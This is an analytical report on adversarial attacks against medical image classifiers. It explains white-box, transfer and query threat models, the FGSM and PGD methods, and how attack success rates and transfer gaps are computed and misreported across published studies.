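# White-box and transfer attack success rates in medical imaging studies

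## White-box, transfer and query attacks on medical image classifiers

A medical image classifier is a program, usually a deep neural network, that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or retinal photograph, and returns a diagnosis or a score for one. An adversarial attack makes small, calculated changes to the image so that the program gets the diagnosis wrong. Such attacks are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and an effective gradient-based method against neural networks to 2013. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) applied adversarial attacks to medical classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer.

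Papers in this field often report attacks that succeed on nearly every image. To interpret such a rate, readers need to know how much the attacker knew about the diagnostic model, which abstracts tend to leave out. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, found that most attack papers on medical images give the attacker full access to the model under attack, which this report calls the target model.

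### What the classifier takes in and returns

The running example is diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. Human graders assign each fundus photograph (a picture of the back of the eye) a stage from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Screening groups these stages into two classes, non-referable (0 and 1) and referable (2 to 4). Referable means that the patient should see a specialist.

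Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, trained networks for this two-class task on a public collection of 88,702 photographs. Their software first cropped each photograph to the round field of view and resized it to 512 × 512 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity, so each image contains 786,432 numbers. An ordinary image file stores each number as an integer from 0 to 255 (8 bits), and software usually rescales these values to a range such as 0 to 1 or −1 to 1 before the network receives them.

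The network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic. Its architecture is the layout of the layers, and its weights are the constants in them, which training has fixed. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1 that is higher for referable disease, and a threshold, such as 0.5, turns the score into a label.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the model. An adversarial example is an image

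$$\hat{x} = x + \delta \quad \text{with} \quad f(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, and the double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single number in the image. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits each change separately, so the attacker may alter all 786,432 numbers at once, each by up to $\epsilon$.

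The correct label $y$ stays the same, on the assumption that such a small change does not alter the image's medical content. Painting the haemorrhages out of an image of a diseased retina or adding a conspicuous patch can also change the model's answer, but these are different kinds of manipulation. Some attacks have no fixed budget and search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. For these attacks, the success rate by itself gives little information, and the size of the perturbation is the more useful measure.

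An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker picked in advance. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes. For example, the only wrong label for a referable eye is "not referable". The distinction matters for models with many possible findings.

A value of $\epsilon$ means nothing without the intensity scale it refers to. To convert it into steps on the usual 8-bit scale, divide by the width of the range and multiply by 255:

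$$\epsilon_{\text{8-bit}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\text{max} - \text{min}} \times 255 .$$

Bortsova and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.02$ on intensities from −1 to 1, so the budget is 1% of the range, or 2.55/255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same $\epsilon$ would be 2% of the range.

| Stated ε | Intensity scale | Share of the full range | 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1 to 1 | 1% | 2.55 |
| 0.02 | 0 to 1 | 2% | 5.1 |
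| 8 | 0 to 255 | 3.1% | 8 |
| 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 30% | 76.5 |

The last two rows are the budgets that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used for small colour photographs and for handwritten digits in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They also point out that a budget above 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 makes no sense, because an attacker who can change every pixel by that much can turn any image into a uniform grey.

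Finlayson and colleagues likewise limit the change to any pixel to $\epsilon = 0.02$, but they don't state the intensity scale, so the limit could be 2.55 or 5.1 steps. The conversion is harder still when the software standardises images by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, because it then requires those constants too.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range. An attacker who must submit an ordinary 8-bit file can therefore change a pixel only in whole steps, so a budget of 2.55 steps allows a change of at most two. Bortsova and colleagues assume that the altered input goes directly into the network, which avoids this small complication in an experiment, but the assumption may not hold in a clinic.

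### Two ways to compute the perturbation

Both standard attacks use the loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when a model with weights $\theta$ gives little probability to the correct label $y$ for an image $x$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while the attacks keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to raise it. This requires the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases.

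Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient once, then adds $\epsilon$ to each pixel value where the gradient is positive and subtracts $\epsilon$ where it is negative. Nearly every pixel value therefore changes by the full budget.

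Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why such tiny changes can have an effect. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the shift therefore grows with the number of inputs. With the 786,432 numbers of the fundus photograph, a made-up average weight magnitude of 0.001 and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the output moves by almost 16. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its upward and downward shifts mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

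Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and checks the direction again before each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

1. Start from the original image, or, as Mądry and colleagues do, from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current, partly altered image $x^{(t)}$.
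3. Move every number by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project (this is the $\Pi_\epsilon$): wherever a number has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step.

Bortsova and colleagues ran 20 rounds with a step size of $\alpha = 0.01$ and an overall limit of $\epsilon = 0.02$. A pixel value can reach that limit in two rounds, and the other 18 allow it to move back if the gradient changes sign. Finlayson and colleagues use $\epsilon$ in the formula where $\alpha$ appears here, but define it in the text as the overall limit.

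The section on stronger attacks covers later methods that add momentum or combine several models. Both formulas contain $\theta$, so an attacker needs a set of weights to compute them, but the weights need not be the target model's.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a description of an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Bortsova and colleagues specify all three. Their attacker wants to cause any misclassification and can alter only the input, only subtly, and only once the model is in use. The attacker cannot submit trial images to the target model and never has its weights. What the attacker knows about the target's architecture, its training data and how its weights were initialized varies between experiments.

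In a white-box attack, the attacker has the most knowledge of the target, including its weights and architecture, and can use these directly in FGSM or PGD. NIST's definition also gives the attacker the training data and training settings, though neither formula needs them. An attacker may get the model through a leaked file or an insider, or may be able to download it, since some researchers, such as Bortsova and colleagues, have published all their trained models.

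A less informed attacker knows the architecture and the training data but not the weights. They can train their own model on the same images, but its weights will differ from the target's because training normally involves chance, in the starting values and in the order of the images. Finlayson and colleagues think this much knowledge is plausible. They point out that most successful medical classifiers start from one of a handful of standard networks already trained on everyday photographs, and that developers tend to publish which one they used. An attacker may also know only the architecture or only the data. When the attacker's model and the target have the same architecture or training data, researchers call this parity, and when they differ, disparity.

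The least-informed attacker knows only the task, for instance that an insurer's software checks fundus photographs for referable retinopathy. They have to find labelled photographs and choose an architecture themselves. In *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) classify the attacker's starting data by quality and quantity, and separately record whether pretrained models are available online.

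On both lower rungs, the attacker uses their own model as a surrogate for the target. They compute the perturbation as in an ordinary white-box attack, with the surrogate's weights $\theta'$ in place of $\theta$ in the formulas, and then send the finished image to the target. This is a transfer attack, and the only uncertainty is whether the error carries over to the target.

An attacker at any of these levels may or may not be allowed to query the target. A query attack submits trial images and uses the target's answers to improve the perturbation. If the target returns a full set of scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing each number in the image slightly up and down and comparing the results. Doing this for every number in the fundus photograph takes about 1.6 million queries for one gradient, so the practical methods in a later section try to use fewer. If the target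 returns only the label, the search is harder. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, fees and the risk of arousing suspicion as the ordinary obstacles to querying. They also describe a case with none of these obstacles, in which the model runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, where the weights stay hidden but queries are unlimited.

| The attacker has | No answers from the target | Answers to trial images |
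|---|---|---|
| The target's weights | White-box attack | White-box attack; the attacker can already run the model at home |
| Its architecture and training data | Transfer attack from a close copy | Query attack, with or without a close copy to help |
| Only the task | Transfer attack from a home-made surrogate | Query attack, with or without a surrogate |

In their review, Suya and colleagues use the term "hybrid attacks" for attacks that use both a surrogate model and the target's outputs. Hybrid attacks count as query attacks here because the attacker must be able to submit trial images to the target.

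### Why "black-box" is not enough

In this report, a black-box attack is any attack without access to the target's weights, though the literature uses the term less consistently. This definition covers four of the six cells in the table, so the term always needs a qualifier.

The same experiment can be labeled black-box, no-box or gray-box, depending on whose definitions are used. Finlayson and colleagues use "black box" for a set of experiments in which they independently trained a second model with the same architecture as the target and transferred adversarial examples from it. The survey by Dong and colleagues classifies these experiments as "no-box" and reserves "black-box" for attacks that query the target. Under NIST's definitions, they are gray-box attacks, because the attacker knows the target's architecture but not its weights. Dong and colleagues' survey uses "gray-box" differently,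 for attacks that require full access to the target while training a generator of adversarial images but not afterwards.

Papers have blurred the distinction between transfer and query attacks for some time. Mądry and colleagues describe transfer attackers as people who lack direct access to the target but know roughly its architecture and training data, then liken this to an attacker who can evaluate the classifier on chosen inputs. A transfer attacker could be an outsider with a public dataset and a graphics card, whereas a query attacker needs an account on the system and leaves a record of every trial image.

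### Measuring success

Accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly at its threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly picked diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly picked healthy one, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. The attack success rate is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. The section on how the rate is calculated discusses whether that share is taken from all images or only from those the model labelled correctly before the attack.

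These measures can differ widely for the same attack. Suppose a model scores two referable eyes at 0.9 and 0.8 and two healthy ones at 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy is 100% and its AUC is 1. An attack then lowers the scores of the referable eyes to 0.7 and 0.6 and raises those of the healthy eyes to 0.9 and 0.8. The AUC falls to 0, the worst possible value, but the attack has succeeded on only half of the images, because both referable eyes still get the correct label.

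The transfer gap is the white-box success rate minus the transfer success rate, for the same target, images, perturbation budget and metric. If a white-box attack fooled a model on 98% of images and a transfer attack on 40%, the gap would be 58 percentage points. Where a paper reports AUC, the equivalent is the fall in AUC under the white-box attack minus the fall under the transfer attack. If the budget or the set of images changes between the two measurements, the result also reflects that change and is a poor measure of transfer.

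White-box and transfer success rates also measure different things. A white-box success proves that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, whoever the attacker is. A transfer success shows that an attacker with a particular surrogate could find one without the target's weights. A perfect white-box attack would succeed on every image where a transfer attack succeeds within the same budget, so its success rate could never be lower. But real white-box attacks such as PGD can miss perturbations that exist, and a higher transfer success rate on the same target is a good sign that the white-box attack was weak.

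## The studies behind the near-total success rates

Much of the case for near-total success on medical images comes from two studies. Finlayson and colleagues released theirs in 2018. Ma, Niu and colleagues ran a wider set of white-box attacks in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), which the journal *Pattern Recognition* published in 2021. Only Finlayson's team also reported transfer success.

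### Three classifiers under one attack

Finlayson and colleagues built three two-class classifiers: one for referable diabetic retinopathy in fundus photographs, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of the skin). Each started as a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, already trained on everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks, or trained them further, on public medical images and kept 12% to 15% of the images for testing.

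The classifiers were respectable for their time, although their settings were not tuned for each task. The AUC was 0.910 for retinopathy, 0.937 for pneumothorax and 0.858 for melanoma. The papers that inspired the three models reported 0.936, 0.90 and 0.91 to 0.94 respectively, though on different data.

The researchers ran PGD for 20 iterations with $\epsilon = 0.02$ to push every image towards the wrong answer. They did this once using the target model and once using a separately trained surrogate.

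| | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy after white-box PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Accuracy after transfer PGD | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| AUC after transfer PGD | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.071 |
| Transfer success, at least | about 100% | 84% | 57% |
| Transfer gap, at most | about 0 points | 16 points | 43 points |

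The last two rows do not come from the paper. They follow from the accuracies, if one counts success only on images that the model first classified correctly. Let $a$ be the accuracy on unaltered images and $a'$ the accuracy after the attack. Then at least $a - a'$ of all images went from right to wrong, so

$$\text{success rate} \;\ge\; \frac{a - a'}{a}.$$

For chest X-rays this gives (94.9 − 15.1) / 94.9 = 84%, for dermoscopy (87.6 − 37.9) / 87.6 = 57%, and for fundus photographs (91.0 − 0.01) / 91.0, or just under 100%.

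These are minimums because an attack can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. The dermoscopy model misclassified 12.4% of the unaltered images. If the attack had corrected all of these, only 25.5% of all images would have been classified correctly both before and after it, and the success rate would be 71%. The rate is between 57% and 71%, probably near the bottom of that range, since the attack always pushed towards the wrong label. The white-box rate is exact because an accuracy of 0% means that every image ended up misclassified.

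Finlayson and colleagues call both kinds of attack highly successful in their abstract, and they note in the text that the transfer attack brought the AUC below 0.10 on all three tasks. Both statements are accurate, but the model still labelled more than a third of the dermoscopy images correctly, so a reader who saw only the AUC would mistake that result for another near-total success. The attack had almost reversed the ranking of malignant and benign images without moving all of them across the classification threshold.

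The experiment also favoured transfer because the surrogate and the target had the same architecture. They probably started from the same ImageNet weights too, since the researchers built each network from a pretrained ResNet-50. The section on what the attacker's model shares with the target covers experiments that vary these conditions.

*Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) gives an idea of how much lower the success rate can be when attacks are computed on a different network from the target. The researchers used the same public X-ray collection but trained two different architectures, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, from scratch to separate "disease" from "no finding". They made two versions of each network that differed in how certain layers summarise neighbouring values. On 200 test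 images, accuracy before any attack was 0.70 to 0.73. Five gradient-based attacks reduced it to 0.00 to 0.01 when computed on the target. When they were computed on the other architecture, accuracy stayed between 0.43 and 0.59, which converts to a minimum success rate of 18% to 39%.

Architecture may not explain the whole difference from Finlayson and colleagues' 84%. The attacks in this experiment had no fixed budget and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the surrogate. A perturbation just large enough to fool one model is less likely to fool another. The classifiers were also weak before any attack. For comparison, labeling every image "no finding" would have scored 0.535, since 107 of the 200 images had none.

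In the same experiments, a reduction in contrast chosen to fool one network raised the other network's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.81. The second network must have correctly classified some altered images whose originals it had got wrong.

### Adversarial patches

Finlayson and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which are conspicuous areas pasted over part of the image. Patches are not limited to small perturbations, so these results do not belong with the PGD figures, but the comparison is useful because both attacks were tested on the same models and tasks.

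The researchers computed each patch over the whole training set instead of a single image, so one patch works on any image. They looked for the pattern that most raised the model's probability for a chosen label, on average over many images, positions and rotations. As a control, they pasted in patches made from real medical images, picking those that the model assigned most confidently to the chosen label.

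| Minimum success rate, from the reported accuracies | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from a real image (control) | 14% | 3% | 23% |
| Patch computed on the target | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch computed on the surrogate | 96% | 90% | 98% |

The control shows that covering part of an image accounts for only a small share of the damage. For the computed patches, the difference between white-box and transfer success is about 4, 10 and 2 percentage points. Dermoscopy had the largest gap of the three tasks under PGD and has the smallest here, with the same architecture on both sides and the same type of image. So the transfer gap is not fixed for a given medical task. A likely reason is that a patch has to work on thousands of images in many positions, and a pattern that general can't depend much on the fine details of one model. The drawback for the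 attacker is that the patch is visible to anyone who looks at the image.

### White-box attacks at smaller budgets

Ma and colleagues wanted to know how small a perturbation could be and still succeed almost every time. They followed Finlayson's data collection, so they had the same three tasks, and they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights for each. They then attacked the models at budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255 with four white-box methods:

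- FGSM, with its single step.
- The basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the FGSM step, here 40 times, starting from the unaltered image.
- PGD with 20 steps from a random starting point.
- The Carlini and Wagner attack (CW), run here like PGD but with a different loss, the margin between the model's score for the correct label and its highest score for a wrong one.

These are the accuracies they report at a budget of 1/255:

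| Attack | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
| BIM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| CW | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

Every iterative attack left accuracy below 1%, but the single-step attack left it at about 30% on dermoscopy, so the success rate depends on the method even with full access to the target. FGSM was also far from completely successful in other white-box tests. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (2022) reports that it lowered accuracy by up to 30% in one study of mammograms and by 36% in another on a lung-screening dataset.

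The table's dermoscopy accuracies after the attacks appear to leave out images that the model had already misclassified, while the 87.62% in the top row includes them. The test set has 533 images, of which the model classified 467 correctly before the attack. An accuracy of 0.21% is impossible with 533 images, because one image would be 0.19%, but it matches one image in 467. Likewise, 0.43% is two images in 467 and 29.98% is 140. If the misclassified images were left out, FGSM's success rate on dermoscopy is 100% minus 29.98%, or about 70%, and the conversion used for Finlayson and colleagues does not apply.

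The chest X-ray model has an AUC of only 0.61 on unaltered images, despite its accuracy of 94%. A model can get both scores if most of the test images are healthy and it labels nearly all the images healthy. The drop to 0% accuracy still shows that tiny perturbations control the model's output, but the model may have been poor at finding collapsed lungs even before the attack.

The scale of the budget is also uncertain, because Ma and colleagues rescaled their images to a range of −1 to 1 but don't say whether $\epsilon$ refers to that range. If it does, 1/255 is half of one 8-bit step. If $\epsilon$ refers to a range of 0 to 1, 1/255 is one whole step. Either way, the budget is far below Finlayson's, which was 2.55 or 5.1 steps.

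Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday ones, for which they cite a perturbation budget of more than 8/255. But that figure is for targeted attacks on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, while their own attacks were untargeted and involved at most four classes. Targeted attacks are harder, which could explain some of the difference in budget. Ma and colleagues suggest that medical images are easier to attack because networks designed for everyday photographs are larger than medical tasks require (see the section on imaging modalities).

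Their other main result was that simple detectors, trained on the target network's internal values, could recognise altered images. The best detector separated these from unaltered images with an AUC above 0.99 for every attack and dataset. A detector trained on FGSM examples also recognised those from the other attacks. However, the attacks in this experiment were not designed to avoid detection. Dong and colleagues describe a later method, by Yao and colleagues, which tries to avoid detection by keeping the network's internal values close to those of unaltered images.

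### Why a rate of 100% cannot rank anything

Each image has a smallest budget at which a given attack fools a given model. Call it $r_i$ for image $i$. The success rate at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of the $N$ images whose $r_i$ is no larger than $\epsilon$:

$$S(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\, i : r_i \le \epsilon \,\}\big| .$$

Once $\epsilon$ exceeds the largest $r_i$, the success rate stays at 100%. The measurement is then saturated and shows only that no $r_i$ is above the budget. Suppose one model fails on every image at 0.2 steps and another fails on every image at 2 steps. At a budget of 2.55 steps, both have a success rate of 100%, although the second model tolerates perturbations ten times as large.

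Ma and colleagues provide an example of this. Besides their first chest X-ray model, they trained one with three classes (no finding, pneumothorax and mass) and one with four (adding nodule), then attacked all three at two perturbation budgets. The table gives each model's accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Budget | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.3/255 | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% |
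| BIM | 0.3/255 | 1.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% |
| PGD | 0.3/255 | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| CW | 0.3/255 | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% |
| FGSM | 1/255 | 1.90% | 2.14% | 0.74% |
| BIM, PGD and CW | 1/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At 1/255, the success rates of the three iterative attacks are too similar to rank the models. Ma and colleagues infer from the differences at 0.3/255 that models with more classes are more vulnerable. The FGSM, BIM and PGD results fit that order, while CW was least successful on the three-class model. The inference is plausible, since an untargeted attack could become easier as the number of available wrong labels grows. But even at 0.3/255, each iterative attack's success rate varies by less than two percentage points across the models, so most of the evidence comes from the FGSM row.

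The budget also has a practical lower limit. At 0.3/255, every pixel value changes by less than half an 8-bit step. If the original image has whole-number intensities, saving the altered one as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every pixel back to its original value and removes the attack. Differences between models at this budget are informative about the networks, but an attacker who has to submit such a file could not use them.

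Finlayson and colleagues' white-box results are also saturated. Accuracy fell to 0.00% on all three tasks, and the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100.0%, which suggests that PGD was allowed a larger perturbation than it needed to change the label. Ma and colleagues' results support this, since they needed at most 1/255 for similar tasks on the same architecture. The white-box results therefore can't show whether fundus photographs, X-rays or skin images are easier to attack, and they didn't indicate how much the tasks would differ under the transfer attack, which left accuracies of 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%.

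In the transfer row, attacks on X-rays and dermoscopy images fell short of near-total success, so the results differ between image types, but they are weak evidence for ranking the three. The paper reports one set of transfer results for each task, and the classifiers differed in accuracy before the attack. A surrogate that learned its task badly could produce the same pattern as an image type that resists transfer.

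A white-box success rate near 100% shows that damaging perturbations exist for nearly every test image, which is enough to refute a claim that the model is robust at that budget. A comparison that avoids this saturation requires either a curve of success rate against budget, like those Ma and colleagues plotted, or the median of the $r_i$.

Success rates can also saturate at zero. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried to fool their networks by changing a single pixel, and the attack failed on the entire test set. This result can't be used to rank the networks either, and shows only that the attack was too weak for greyscale X-rays of that kind.

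### How later papers repeated the figures

In 2019 Finlayson and a larger group of co-authors wrote about the subject for a general scientific readership in *Science*. Ma and colleagues cite the article as confirmation that attacks can compromise medical deep learning systems, and add that attackers can manipulate diagnoses "arbitrarily". They give no transfer success rate in their introduction.

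The introduction does give a white-box figure, a fall in accuracy from above 87% to almost 0%, but it credits this to a different study, by Paschali and colleagues, and then describes the drop in that study as marginal and variable. The numbers fit Finlayson and colleagues much better, whose lowest accuracy on unaltered images was 87.6% before white-box PGD reduced it to 0%, so the credit looks like a mistake. The introduction also doesn't mention that the fall required the target's weights, or that a transfer attack on the same skin images left an accuracy of 37.9%.

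Later papers used Ma and colleagues' paper as a reference point. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review of attacks in ophthalmology, starts its discussion with it. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* reports that "white-box" tests of the same four methods, with a ResNet-50 on three datasets, reduced performance by 100% in some cases, but it omits the budget. These are almost certainly Ma and colleagues' tests. The explanation that oversized networks cause the vulnerability also recurs, for example in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (2024).

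These results can look broader than they are. Ma and colleagues used the same tasks, image collections, architecture and ImageNet starting point as Finlayson and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent samples of medical AI. Even their accuracies on unaltered fundus and dermoscopy images agree to the first decimal place. Together, the two papers provide a thorough white-box test of one fine-tuned network on three public datasets.

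### How many studies test only white-box attacks

No review from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted the medical attack studies that test only white-box attacks. Reviews tend to sort the literature in other ways. In *Security and Privacy in Machine Learning for Health Systems*, de Aguiar, Traina and Traina (2023) collected 17 attack papers and reported that four used FGSM, three used generative networks and two used PGD, but they did not group the papers by what the attacker knew.

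The survey by Dong and colleagues lists 58 attack studies from 2018 to 2024 with the attacker's access in each, which allows a rough count. Of these, 33 (57%) tested only white-box attacks. Another 17 (29%) included an attack that used neither weights nor queries, which the survey calls "no-box". Most of these are presumably transfer attacks, though at least two add watermarks to the image. The remaining eight studies used queries or a trained generator of adversarial images. Only 13 of the 58 studies (22%) had both a white-box and a no-box test, the minimum needed to calculate a transfer gap.

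The list covers segmentation and a few other tasks as well as classification, and it depends on one team's search and labels. It also counts every study equally, regardless of size or influence. Still, it supports the survey's statement that most of the work is white-box, and there is little sign of change since then. *LatAtk* (2025), which proposes a transfer method for medical images, describes full knowledge of the target as a prevalent assumption in attack research.

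### Newer architectures

The ResNet-50 results date from 2018 to 2021, and newer architectures may not behave the same way. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025), no earlier benchmark had systematically compared architectures under one standard set of attacks on a realistic medical imaging task. The paper names ResNet, DenseNet and ConvNeXt as examples of different designs, and calls it an open question whether any design inherently gives better protection.

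A network may keep a high accuracy under white-box attack for reasons other than its architecture. Training on adversarial examples can make a network more robust, and a smaller attack budget would make any network look better. A network can also appear robust when the attack cannot find a useful direction from its gradients. Finlayson and colleagues mention a series of promising defences that relied on this effect and that other researchers quickly broke. An easy way to check for this effect is to run a transfer attack from another network, at the same budget and on the same images, since it should not succeed more often than the white-box attack.

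## How the success rate is calculated

The white-box and transfer success rates are both fractions. The numerator is the number of images that the target gets wrong under attack, and the denominator is the number of images that the researchers chose to include. This choice varies between papers, so the same model outputs can give a large or small gap between the two rates. The gap can almost disappear if the target is inaccurate enough before the attack.

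### Four denominators

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, the target and the surrogate each classify 800 of the unaltered images correctly, but not the same 800. The attacker uses the surrogate to compute a perturbation for every image, then sends the altered images to the target. The attack is weak and does not always fool even the surrogate. An image "fools" the surrogate if the surrogate was right before the attack and wrong after it.

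| Correct before the attack | Images | Fool the surrogate | Target wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 700 | 500 | 210 |
| Only the target | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Only the surrogate | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neither model | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 480 |

Of the 210 errors in the first row, 200 fall on images that also fooled the surrogate. The attack corrects none of the target's original mistakes. These outputs give four different transfer success rates:

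| Denominator | Errors / images | Transfer success | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 480 / 1,000 | 48% | 52 points |
| Images the target first classified correctly | 280 / 800 | 35% | 65 points |
| Images both models first classified correctly | 210 / 700 | 30% | 70 points |
| Images that fooled the surrogate | 300 / 600 | 50% | 50 points |

The last column assumes a white-box attack that makes the target misclassify all 1,000 images, so white-box success is 100% with any denominator.

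A rate over all images includes the target's ordinary mistakes. Let $a$ be the target's accuracy on unaltered images and $s$ the success rate on the images it first classified correctly. If the attack corrects no mistakes, the rate over all images is

$$S_{\text{all}} = (1-a) + a\,s ,$$

and subtracting the transfer rate from the white-box rate gives

$$\text{gap}_{\text{all}} = a\,(s_{\text{white-box}} - s_{\text{transfer}}) .$$

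In the example this is 0.8 × 65 = 52 points. If the target's clean accuracy were 10%, the same 65 points would shrink to 6.5, and an attack that did nothing would have a "success rate" of 90%.

The success rate is commonly calculated over all images, as one minus the accuracy on adversarial examples. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues describe this as the traditional success rate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2023).

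A success rate that counts only images the target classified correctly before the attack is suitable for most security questions, because an attacker gains nothing by altering an image that the model already gets wrong. Requiring the surrogate to be correct as well removes its ordinary mistakes from the comparison, but it also removes difficult images. The remaining images probably lie further from the target's decision boundary, which lowers the success rate.

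Calculating the rate only over images that fooled the surrogate distinguishes attacks that fail to transfer from attacks that fail on the surrogate itself. This rate also fits an attacker who tests each image on the surrogate and submits only those that worked. In the example, however, 100 of the 300 errors are on images the target misclassified even before they were perturbed. Without these images, the rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

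Comparing success rates with different denominators can hide the gap between white-box and transfer attacks. Suppose a weaker white-box attack succeeds on 48% of the images that the target classified correctly before the attack. The transfer rate is also 48%, but over all images, so the two attacks appear equally effective. Over only the images that the target classified correctly before the attack, the transfer rate is 35%, which is 13 points below the white-box rate.

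The numerator can vary too. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, attacked classifiers of everyday photographs and counted only images that both the source and target models had first classified correctly. One attack, computed on a DenseNet-121 and transferred to a VGG-19, caused an error on 91.9% of these images but produced the attacker's intended label on only 21.7%. A second version caused errors on fewer images (81.2%) but produced the intended label on more (29.0%), so which version is better depends on whether the attacker wants any error or a specific label.

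### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy depends on how common each class is. Suppose a test set has 950 healthy images and 50 diseased ones, and the model correctly classifies 930 of the healthy images and 40 of the diseased ones. Its accuracy is 97%. An attack that makes the model classify every diseased image as healthy adds 40 errors, so accuracy falls only to 93%, even though the attack succeeded on every diseased image that the model had classified correctly. Separate rates for diseased and healthy images would make this obvious.

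Accuracy also depends on the threshold. If a clinic lowers the threshold to catch more disease, an attacker has to lower a diseased image's score further to hide the disease, but can cause a false alarm by raising a healthy image's score less. The success rates in the two directions change even though the network and the perturbations stay the same.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it can stay unchanged under an attack that works in only one direction. In the earlier example of four eyes, the model scored the diseased eyes 0.9 and 0.8 and the healthy ones 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose an attacker who wants unnecessary referrals raises only the healthy eyes' scores, to 0.7 and 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the model now refers both healthy patients, but the AUC remains 1 because every diseased eye still scores higher than every healthy one.

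A further difficulty arises when papers express the AUC under attack as a percentage of the clean AUC, as Bortsova and colleagues do in brackets beside their results. A ratio of this kind treats 0 as the absence of skill, but for AUC that point is 0.5. A chance-corrected version is

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{attack}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}} - 0.5} ,$$

which is 100% when the attack has no effect, 0% when the scores are no better than chance and negative when the ranking is partly reversed. The table applies it to three of their averages.

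| Target under transfer attack | Clean AUC | AUC under attack | Reported percentage | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.50 | 65% | 0% |
| Fundus photographs, not pretrained | 0.86 | 0.44 | 51% | −17% |
| Fundus photographs, not pretrained, small training set | 0.61 | 0.60 | 99% | about 90% |

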